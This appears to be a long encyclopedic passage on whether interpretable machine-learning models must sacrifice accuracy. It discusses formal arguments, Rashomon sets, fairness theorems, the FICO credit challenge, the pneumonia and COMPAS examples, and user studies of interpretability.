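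A day later, the programme manager David Gunning presented slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, with a chart that plotted model families by accuracy and explainability. The chart was not based on data, and Gunning marked explainability as "notional". He used the chart to show what DARPA hoped to change by developing new methods that would be easier to explain and still accurate. Rudin later criticised it.

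### Restricted classes and lost information

The formal argument for a cost, that the best interpretable model cannot beat the best model of any kind, is stronger than either of these. A classifier that decides from a few outputs can lose accuracy at two points. Its components may discard useful information, and its combining rule may be too simple to use what remains. In terms of the lowest possible error,

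full input, any rule ≤ outputs, any rule ≤ outputs, weighted sum

The inequality on the left holds because anyone who has the full input can compute the outputs from it and then apply the best rule for combining them. Suppose two equally large groups of loan applicants produce identical outputs but differ in some detail that the outputs omit. In one group 10% default, and in the other 70% do. A lender who sees the full input predicts repayment for the first group and default for the second, and so misclassifies 10% of the first and 30% of the second, or 20% overall. A lender who sees only the outputs can't tell the groups apart, so no combining rule can do better than predicting repayment for everyone, which is wrong 40% of the time.

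If the default rates were 10% and 30%, the lender would predict repayment for both groups with or without the missing detail, and the error would be 20% either way. Discarding information therefore lowers accuracy only if the information would have changed a decision. It can still lower the AUC, because the full input lets the lender rank one group above the other. The argument also assumes that the outputs come from the input alone. A component that also looked up court records would add information, and a few outputs could be more accurate than the best decision based on the original input.

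The loss from the combining rule is easiest to see when the outputs discard no information. A shop might check card payments with two yes/no outputs, whether the card is from the US and whether the buyer is in the US. Suppose each answer is yes half the time, independently of the other, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the answers differ, a pattern called "exclusive or".

| Card from the US | Buyer in the US | Fraudulent | Flagged if there is at least one yes |
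|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes (wrong) |

A weighted sum flags a payment when w₁a + w₂b ≥ t, where a and b are 1 for yes and 0 for no. To get all four rows right it would need

0 < t,  w₁ ≥ t,  w₂ ≥ t,  w₁ + w₂ < t

But if both weights are at least t, their sum is at least 2t, which is more than t because t is positive. So every weighted sum gets at least one row wrong. Each row covers a quarter of payments, so a weighted sum is right at most 75% of the time. Flagging payments with at least one yes reaches that limit. A rule with an interaction is right 100% of the time, because a + b − 2ab equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree.

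Common training methods do not even reach 75% here. Half of the payments with US cards are fraudulent, and so are half of the rest, so neither output's answer is evidence of fraud by itself. Every likelihood ratio is 1, so naive Bayes gives every payment a 50% probability of fraud. With enough data, logistic regression sets both weights to zero. The two outputs are independent across all payments but completely dependent within each class, where one answer always determines the other.

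The example shows a limitation of weighted sums more than of interpretability, since anyone can read a table with four rows. The shop could also replace both outputs with a single output for whether the two countries match, but that output would have to depend on both variables. A designer who insists on source-disjoint outputs and a weighted sum could not get above 75% accuracy.

With many variables, nobody can write out the full table, and the useful combinations may have no names. Images are the standard case because, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out, a single pixel gives no relevant clue to the model's decision. In results Breiman reported on handwritten digits, each an image of 256 pixels, a single tree misclassified 17.1%, a forest 6.2% and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. A support vector machine had the lowest error, 4.1%. It used a weighted sum that could include products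 of up to four pixel values as well as single pixels. There are about 186 million such products, so even this additive rule is far too large to read. Breiman concluded that it is often better to add combinations of variables than to look for a few that contain most of the information.

### When the restricted class wins

These inequalities leave out estimation error, which arises because training chooses a model using a limited sample. Dziugaite and colleagues included it to work out when requiring interpretability reduces accuracy. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that someone can label each model in a class as interpretable or not without looking at the training data, and that training then picks whichever model labeled interpretable makes the fewest errors on that data.

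A class's estimation error depends on how far its models' training errors can be from their true errors. Let G be the largest such gap for any model in the class. The model that training picks may look better than it is by up to G, and the best model may look worse than it is by up to G. The picked model's true error can therefore exceed the best model's by at most 2G. Removing models from a class can reduce G but cannot increase it, which is how a restriction can help.

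A standard result puts an upper limit on G that shrinks roughly as

√(d / m)

where m is the number of training cases. The number d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of cases for which the class contains a model that fits every possible assignment of labels. With ten yes/no outputs, d is 11 for weighted sums with a threshold. It is 1,024 for a table that makes a separate decision for each combination of answers. On the same data, the limit for the table is almost ten times as high.

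Some of the table's errors come from having too few applicants for each combination. A lender with 3,000 past applicants would have about three for each of the 1,024 combinations. Suppose 30% of applicants with one particular combination default. The best decision is to predict repayment for all of them, which is wrong 30% of the time. But in 21.6% of samples of three, two or more applicants will have defaulted, and the table will then predict default for everyone with that combination and be wrong 70% of the time. Its average error on these applicants is therefore 38.6%, which includes 8.6 percentage points of estimation error. A weighted sum estimates its 11 numbers from all 3,000 applicants, so its estimation error is much smaller. It will be more accurate than the table unless ignoring interactions adds more error than the better estimates remove.

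Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. If the training cases far outnumber the VC dimension of the larger class, estimation error is small whether or not the choice is restricted to interpretable models. The restriction then lowers accuracy if no interpretable model is close to the best one overall, and otherwise hardly changes it. In the card-payment example, more data cannot bring the weighted sum's error below 25%, while the table's lowest possible error is zero. With a moderate amount of data, the restriction can reduce estimation error enough for the interpretable class to match or exceed the larger class's accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), which adopts the same framework, describes a trade-off as a case in which no accurate model is interpretable.

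However, a smaller class does not always have much less estimation error. A large class may behave like a small one on the data that occur, so restricting it may reduce the error only slightly. The larger class's estimation error can also shrink faster if that class contains a nearly perfect model and the interpretable class does not. The upper bound on its error may then shrink as d/m instead of √(d/m). Ignoring constants, the bound for a class with d = 1,000 at the faster rate equals the bound for a class with d = 10 at the slower rate when there are 100,000 training cases, and is lower with more. Black boxes should therefore have their clearest advantage on tasks with plenty of data and little randomness in the labels.

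Requiring an interpretable form can also reduce accuracy by making a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three lists of conditions, such as "flag an applicant who has late payments and heavy debt, or a short job history and low income, or a recent default and no savings". Even if a perfect rule of this kind exists, finding it is intractable in general, like finding Nock's smallest committee of rules. But any such rule is equivalent to a longer list of requirements, all of which must hold. Each requirement combines one condition from each of the three lists and is met if at least one of them is true. With two conditions in each list, the rule above becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 requirements. A computer can learn rules in this longer form efficiently, although it needs more data. Both forms make the same decisions, so in this case the loss of accuracy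 comes entirely from the difficulty of finding the short form.

The framework assumes that the judgment of whether a model is understandable does not depend on the training data. This is unrealistic, because people often train a model first and then decide whether they understand it. Dziugaite and colleagues left that case as an open problem.

### Whether simple rules are also less fair

*Disciplining Deliberation* notes that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal. One common goal is to check that a classifier treats groups fairly, and supporters of simple models often accept some loss of accuracy in return. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a rule can make it less fair as well as less accurate.

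In their model, an institution admits the applicants with the highest scores until its places are full. Applicants belong to either an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. Efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to D. A simple rule divides applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, as a shallow decision tree does, and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average value. To count as a simplification, the rule must put applicants of different value together in at least one cell.

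The proof assumes that applicants with the same features have the same value whichever group they belong to, and that every combination of features occurs in both groups. The disadvantage condition requires the ratio of A to D applicants to be higher for the more valuable of any two combinations of features. The proof also assumes that average values don't coincide by accident, and that the institution knows the true average of every cell, so there is no estimation error.

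A round-number version of their main example has 1,000 applicants from each group and two features, a degree and experience. Only applicants with both are of much value to the employer.

| Degree | Experience | Applicants from A | Applicants from D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 720 | 20 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 180 | 80 | Nearly 0 |
| No | Yes | 80 | 180 | Nearly 0 |
| No | No | 20 | 720 | 0 |

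An employer that simplifies by looking only at degrees has 1,000 applicants in the top cell. If it fills 500 jobs at random from that cell, it gets on average 370 valuable employees and 50 people from group D. It does better on both counts if it first hires the 20 applicants from D who have both qualifications and then fills the other 480 jobs at random from the remaining degree holders, which gives on average about 373 valuable employees and 59 people from D. The two rules give the same result if the employer has at least 1,000 jobs to fill.

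Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule allows an improvement of this kind. Some cell must contain D applicants who are better than the cell's average or A applicants who are worse. Moving some of those D applicants up the ranking, or some of those A applicants down, raises both efficiency and equity for some numbers of places and never lowers either. A more general version of the theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to people of different value. It therefore applies to a scorecard that ranks each points total by the true average value of the people who get it.

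Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that simplification gives decision-makers a reason to discriminate. Among degree holders, 80% of those from A are valuable, compared with 20% of those from D. An employer that ignores experience can therefore hire better people on average by preferring group A. If it considered both degree and experience, group membership would add no information. They see a parallel in "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, racial gaps in callbacks from employers widened after such laws took effect.

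In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Sushant Agarwal calls the disadvantage condition restrictive and also objects to measuring fairness by the share of places that go to group D. In the example above, an employer with 740 jobs could hire exactly the 740 people with both qualifications. Only 2.7% of them are from D, so a rule that makes no mistakes gets a low equity score. Agarwal instead counts errors and gives more weight to those that hurt group D, such as rejecting a good applicant from D or accepting a bad one from A. With this measure, and without the disadvantage condition, Agarwal still proves that any simplified rule that ignores group membership can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate.

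A better reply is that the theorem proves only that an improved rule exists. It gives no reason to expect that a black box trained for accuracy will be that rule. With 740 jobs, the most accurate rule hires 20 people from D, while the degree-only rule hires 74 on average. An institution that replaced its simple rule with a more accurate black box could therefore reduce equity, and would have to examine the black box to find out. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people can detect and debate bias much more easily in an interpretable model.

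The improved rule can also be easy to understand, as in "Hire people from D with both qualifications, then other degree holders." This fails the definition of a simple rule only because one cannot describe the cell "other degree holders" by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that theirs is one of several definitions of simplicity, and that simplification is only one route to interpretability. The improved rule uses group membership, which the law may forbid. They answer that the groups may reflect something like geographic disadvantage, which institutions often consider openly.

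Experimental results are less uniform than the theorem suggests. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examined scoring systems for COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend. Stricter limits on model size narrowed the range of fairness the models could reach, so designers had less room to choose a fairer one. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that the trade-off between interpretability and fairness is complex in practice and depends on the data.

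## The view that the cost can usually be avoided

Cynthia Rudin is a leading opponent of the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, which she calls a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her claim doesn't rule out that an interpretable model will be less accurate on some dataset. She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of credit records, complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones when the data is well prepared. When she wrote the paper, she had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box.

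Rudin has not softened this position since. Rudin wrote in the 2021 slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models* that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off. INFORMS, a professional society for analytics and operations research, summarised Rudin's keynote at its 2026 Analytics+ conference as an argument that the trade-off is unnecessary and "often simply wrong".

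Rudin objects that the DARPA chart depicts no real experiment. Even a chart based on data could mislead by comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, or by keeping the dataset fixed. In practice, analysts look at their results, correct the data and train again, and Rudin argues that they do this better when they understand the model.

### Many good models, some of them simple

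Rudin's explanation of why accurate interpretable models should exist starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains all the models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f for which

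L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

Here L̂ is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model that minimizes it, and θ is a tolerance. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of training cases and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of models in the class that belong to the set.

The argument is that a limited number of cases is not enough to tell which of many models is truly best, so the Rashomon set is often large. If its members also make varied predictions, a simpler model can probably match at least one of them closely. That simpler model would be almost as accurate as the one it matches, so it would probably belong to the set too.

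Semenova, Rudin and Parr make this precise in two ways. In one, the simpler class is a random sample from the complex class. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set. If the simpler class has 526 models, the chance that none of them is in the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the complex class is in the set, the simpler class needs 5,156 models to keep that chance at 0.5%.

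They acknowledge that nobody would really choose a simple class at random, and their own measurements show that the argument from random choice proves little. For decision trees of depth seven, the ratios they count as large are around 10⁻³⁷ percent, or one good tree in 10³⁹. With 20 yes/no variables there are only about 3 × 10¹¹ trees of depth three, and a random sample of that many depth-seven trees would almost certainly contain no good tree. The argument works only if simple models are much better than randomly chosen ones.

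The other version replaces chance with closeness. Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. Suppose also that the error is smooth, so that moving a distance δ changes it by at most Kδ for some constant K. The simple neighbour of the best complex model then satisfies

L̂(simple) ≤ L̂(best) + Kδ

and belongs to the Rashomon set whenever Kδ is at most θ. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that a larger set contains more such models, at least one for each separate ball of radius δ that fits inside it.

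This proof is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption about neighbours. Step functions, which include decision trees, can approximate a wide range of smooth functions if they have enough steps. In one result that Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite, the error shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps and d is the number of variables. With 23 variables, halving the error could take 2²³ (more than eight million) times as many steps. That is a worst case, and real data usually require fewer, but it means that a close neighbour from a "simple" class may still be too large to read.

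To test the theory in practice, Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Where the ratio was large, all five methods had training accuracies within about 5 points of one another and did almost as well on new cases as on the training data. However, 5 points is a wide margin, since a difference of 3 could matter a great deal to a lender or a hospital.

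The experiment suggests an easy test, which is to run the standard methods and compare their performance. If they all perform alike, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. The search is still necessary because both proofs show that a simple model exists, by counting models or measuring distances, without producing it. Finding it means minimising the error within the simple class, which is NP-hard for many kinds of short rule list, small tree and scorecard.

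### Why noisy labels help

Large Rashomon ratios are common in data about people. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to randomness in the labels. Whether someone repays a loan or returns to prison depends partly on unrecorded events, such as a new job or an illness.

A small calculation shows one effect of such noise. Suppose tree A errs on 10% of cases and tree B on 15%, and chance then flips each label with probability ρ. A tree that was wrong with probability e is now wrong with probability

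e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

With ρ = 20%, A is wrong on 26% of cases and B on 29%, so the gap between them has fallen from 5 points to 3. If the tolerance is 4 points, this brings B into the Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path from noise to simple models, which passes through the decisions of the person who trains them. The path begins with variance. A model that errs with probability e has a loss of 1 on that share of cases and 0 on the rest, so the variance of its loss is e(1 − e). For tree A it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the true Rashomon set, which uses true error in place of training error, satisfies

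true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(M/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(M/δ))

where n is the number of training cases, M is the number of models in that set, and σ² is the largest variance among them. If M stays the same, the change in variance for tree A would raise the second term by 46%.

As noise increases, an analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice a growing gap between training and test performance and switch to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased, as did the chosen number of trees in a boosted ensemble. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that this holds even if a complex process generated the data, because the analyst still has to avoid fitting the noise.

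At the end of the path, the analyst is working with a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the models are good, because the number of bad models increases faster than the number of good ones as a class grows. With 20 yes/no variables, there are up to 20³ = 8,000 ways to choose the questions in a full tree of depth two, and up to 20⁷, more than a billion, at depth three. Semenova and colleagues measured the fraction of good models on 19 datasets, for trees of depth one to seven or for linear models with one to four variables, and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

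They also prove the result for full decision trees, under two main assumptions. Some variables must be too uninformative to produce a good tree alone, and in every good tree, each leaf must classify at least θn more training cases correctly than incorrectly. They write that both assumptions usually hold in practice, but the one about leaves is demanding. With a tolerance of 5%, each leaf needs at least a twentieth of the data, so a tree can have no more than 20 leaves. This excludes a full tree of depth five, which has 32. At that tolerance, the evidence for deeper trees comes from the experiments.

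A high ratio also doesn't show by itself that simple models are accurate, because it compares them only with the best simple model. In the card-payment example, where a payment is fraudulent exactly when the countries of card and buyer differ, every tree with a single question is wrong half the time. These trees all tie for best, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible, even though a tree with two levels makes no errors. The link to accuracy comes from the cross-validation step, in which the analyst found that the simpler class did better on held-out data.

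Noise can help without any analyst. Semenova and colleagues define *pattern diversity* as the average share of cases on which two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree. They prove that it is at most

2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ

where L is the lowest training error. With a tolerance of 1 point, good models can disagree on at most 13% of cases when the best error is 5%, but on up to 45% when it is 30%. The formula gives only an upper limit, so Semenova and colleagues also flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set grew, and in most datasets diversity did too. They note that the connection between noise and these measures still rests mostly on experiments.

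Noise makes the loss of accuracy smaller and harder to detect in a limited sample, but does not eliminate it. In the example with two trees, the better one keeps a lead of 3 points however much data there is. The argument is therefore strongest for datasets of moderate size with unpredictable outcomes, as in much of medicine, lending and criminal justice.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released the homeowner loan data and invited researchers to submit explainable models. Rudin recalls that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. The summary of the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* says one team did not follow the rules because it submitted a fully interpretable model. When FICO announced the winners, it described the task more loosely, as building models that were both highly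 accurate and explainable.

The team was Rudin's, and it entered the model with ten sub-scores. In Rudin's slides, the model has an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806, about the same as the best black-box results of 73% and 0.80. FICO gave the model a special recognition prize. First prize went to a team from IBM, whose model used six questions and reached 71.8% accuracy. Rudin's slides put its AUC at only 0.62, which is puzzling. The AUC of a yes/no rule is the average of its accuracy on defaulters and its accuracy on repayers, if ties count as half. In data with about equal numbers of each, that average should be close to the overall accuracy.

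To read one applicant's result, a loan officer would start with a sub-score. The simplest uses a single variable, the external risk estimate, and Chen and colleagues print its table of points:

| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| 81 or more | −1.094 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 71–75 | +0.269 |
| 64–70 | +1.017 |
| 63 or less | +1.799 |

One applicant in their demonstration falls in the lowest range and gets 1.799 points. Once the sub-score's constant is included, this becomes an 81.9% risk of default based on that variable alone. The final model then adds the ten weighted risks.

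The applicant labelled "Demo 1" has a final risk of 95.2%, or 2.99 in natural log-odds. The largest terms in the sum are 1.973 for late payments and 1.947 for the age of the applicant's accounts. If a better payment record halved the late-payment term, the log-odds would fall to 2.00 and the risk to 88%. The officer can then look inside the two sub-scores for reasons. Chen and colleagues list four: a recent serious late payment, too few accounts without late payments, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. The last reason is redundant, since anyone who meets the 48-month condition also meets the 69-month one.

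A subtler problem with ranking terms by size is that a large term may be large for most applicants. Every sub-score is a probability and no weight is negative, so all ten terms raise the risk and the constant has to bring the total back down. If an average applicant's late-payment term were 1.5, only 0.47 of Demo 1's 1.973 would set this applicant apart. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, compared the model's own explanations with a score that measures how the decision changes when a variable takes other applicants' values. The two were very close, and where they differed, it was because the model's explanation is based only on the applicant and not on the rest of the population. Subtracting each term's average across applicants would largely fix this.

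The table of points also does not explain the external risk estimate, which is an outside source's summary of other risk markers. An applicant can see that a value of 61 earns 1.799 points, but not why the value is 61.

Chen and colleagues found that nearly every method performed about equally well after they had divided the variables into ranges. Ordinary logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.731 and an AUC of 0.801. A version of their model without the ten groups reached 0.736 and 0.805, so the grouping did not reduce performance and improved it almost not at all. Dividing the variables into ranges mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and raised the accuracy of a two-layer neural network from 0.684 to 0.731.

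The dataset also suits Rudin's argument because it has only about 10,000 cases, all from people already judged to be at risk, and default is hard to predict. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to it, pattern diversity stayed about the same, probably because the data were already noisy.

### Errors that people can see

Rudin argues that interpretable models can match black boxes and may even end up more accurate, because people who understand a model can find its mistakes. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the dataset and abandon false assumptions about it, which improved performance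 far more. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and had meaningful features.

In the best-known case, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Researchers had attempted this in the 1990s, when a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. But a separate program that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The earlier researchers decided not to use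 the neural network, since it might have learned the same rule, or others like it that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on about 14,000 patients. They used an additive model, which has a separate curve for each variable and adds up the values, and also tried a version with terms for selected pairs of variables. A doctor can inspect, remove or redraw any term.

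| Model | AUC for death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but here the term was visible and a doctor could correct it. The readable form lost no accuracy on this task, as measured by AUC, but this does not show that correcting errors raises accuracy. Asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so deleting the asthma term would probably lower the measured AUC slightly. The correction would help only when hospitals used the model to decide who gets that care. This benefit is important, but a comparison on held-out data from the same hospitals cannot detect it.

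A further objection to Rudin's stronger claim is that a team could use an interpretable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the result. Rudin accepts black boxes during development, for example to find out what performance is possible. In the credit data, dividing the variables into ranges helped both XGBoost and the interpretable models. The grid project is good evidence that understanding a model helps people improve their data, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be interpretable.

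Complex models can also lose accuracy through errors in their inputs. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, needs more than 130 answers. If people mistype 1% of answers, a set of 130 has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules and COMPAS had similar error rates, but the rules need only age, sex and number of prior offences, so a clerk has far fewer chances to mistype something.

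### What it takes to avoid the cost

Most of these examples come from people who already held the view. Rudin co-wrote the credit model and worked on the grid project. COMPAS is a weak comparison because experts designed it by hand, without a machine-learning algorithm. The credit challenge is better evidence because FICO chose the data, although Rudin's team ran the black boxes that its model was compared with. To show that interpretable models are usually as accurate, someone would have to compare methods on many datasets that neither side chose. Rudin has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods too, which could produce some of this evidence. Companies that sell black boxes have an incentive to show that their models are more accurate, so a tie in their reports would be convincing.

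Meeting the condition about meaningful features takes a lot of work. Credit bureaus had already turned years of raw transactions into the 23 variables in the homeowner data. FICO specified which of them should only raise or only lower the risk, and Chen and colleagues used knowledge of the field to group them. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take significant effort and expertise, but argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model would be worse. That seems right for bail or intensive care, but it is less obvious for a small company sorting its customer emails.

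Computing power is another expense. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Finding the best scorecard is harder. If each of 20 variables can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21²⁰ (about 3 × 10²⁶) possible scorecards. The program RiskSLIM can find the best one, or nearly the best, in a few minutes when the number of variables is moderate. Rudin hoped that later methods would handle problems ten times as large. Older programs that build trees one question at a time may use 200 conditions when five would be enough, so studies that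 test only those programs can overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability.

Rudin names computer vision as a harder case. Deep learning has brought major gains there, and a short list of pixels would explain nothing. Rudin's answer is a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But a deep network still computes each similarity, and nobody could follow that calculation by hand. Rudin argues that interpretability has to mean something different in each field, and so counts the model as interpretable. It would still be a black box under Lipton's strictest test, which requires a person to work through every step.

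## The view that there is no single trade-off

Some researchers doubt that models can be ranked simply by how interpretable they are, although people who disagree about how much accuracy an interpretable model loses usually agree on which models are interpretable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can measure interpretability directly. A designer can change the number of variables in a model, or show people its weights, and then measure how well people predict its output or notice its errors. The same change may help with one of these and hurt the other. A regulator asking why one person was refused a loan also has different needs from a data scientist looking for a bug.

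### Whether the choice needs moral values

Many philosophers of machine learning think that choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a moral judgment. A less accurate model may delay diagnoses and an opaque one may escape human oversight, so someone must decide which harm is worse. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that this judgment is often unnecessary. By their definition, a trade-off exists only if no model achieves both goals and the choice between the goals is hard, meaning that each option is better in some respect and neither is clearly better overall.

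Sometimes one model is both accurate and interpretable. Proponents of this view cite Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests, which is about as accurate as COMPAS and easy to read. In other cases, the choice between an accurate model and an interpretable one is easy. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists can treat its predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment. Scientists are far from understanding how proteins fold, so for now prediction matters more than understanding, and choosing the opaque model requires no moral judgment.

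Medical images are harder, because doctors need accurate predictions and need to know when to distrust them. Grote and Buchholz point to a neural network that analyses mammograms by comparing parts of a new image with learned examples, as Rudin's bird classifier does. It is almost as accurate as the best available models. But they acknowledge that calling it "interpretable" changes the word's meaning from "simple" to "reasoning in a way doctors recognise".

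Grote and Buchholz's argument assumes that the model's purpose is already settled, and even then it leaves some choices open. Suppose an opaque model misses 10 tumours in 1,000 scans and a readable one misses 12, but doctors can catch some of the readable model's mistakes. If they catch three, fewer tumours are missed with the readable model, and people can also check its decisions. If they catch only one, the hospital has to weigh one more missed tumour against the value of being able to check decisions. That is a moral question, and Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no purely factual solution.

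Grote and Buchholz also know of no proof that the trade-off exists. The best model of any kind is at least as accurate as the best interpretable one, but this doesn't prove a trade-off, since the two can be equally accurate. Proving that the interpretable model is less accurate requires a definition of "interpretable". If it means a weighted sum of two yes/no answers, the card-payment example proves it. But Grote and Buchholz doubt that any one definition suits every field.

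### Two variables or eight, with weights visible or hidden

Only experiments can show whether a few visible terms help people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models predicted an amount instead of a class, but they were ordinary weighted sums. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-variable model was

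price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-variable model was about equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments in the experiment. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the four versions and another 252 had no model. People who saw two variables with visible weights were much better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. They were also more confident in it than people who saw eight variables with hidden weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely. On typical apartments, people using the model would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its predictions.

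The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than if it had one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this inflated figure less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people who had a model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results.

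The other two experiments suggest a reason. When people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant among people who were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suspect that in the first two experiments, people who could see the weights correctly expected a high prediction and stayed close to it, while people who couldn't see them wrongly assumed the model would account for the unusual layout and so started from a lower figure.

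In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights made the largest errors both in predicting the model's output and in estimating prices.

A few visible terms therefore produce the kind of understanding that Lipton called simulatability, but they don't guarantee that people will notice when the sum is wrong in a particular case. Checking the model itself is a different task, and visible terms can help with it. The researchers designed their odd apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model overvalued bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. Likewise, a doctor can find the asthma error by reading the pneumonia model's curves, without having a particular patient in mind.

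### Decision trees, linear formulas and random forests

Those participants all used linear models, even when the weights were hidden. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared different types of model on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect.

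Each task had its own survey of 168 people, who worked in schools or in real estate. Every participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some participants also saw a SHAP chart for each of the random forest's cases. Participants predicted the model's output for one student or house, and then named the variable that mattered most in the model overall.

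Neither survey found a statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either question. Participants in both surveys rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. On the student data, people predicted the plain forest's output best. On the housing data, they predicted the plain forest's output significantly worse than the tree's, and did best with the forest that came with SHAP charts. People had the most trouble naming the most important variable for the tree, because many chose whatever was at the top or bottom of the diagram. In the housing survey, 30 people chose living area for the tree, 24 chose floor area above ground and 20 chose the building's grade. With the linear formula, 71 of 84 people gave the same answer.

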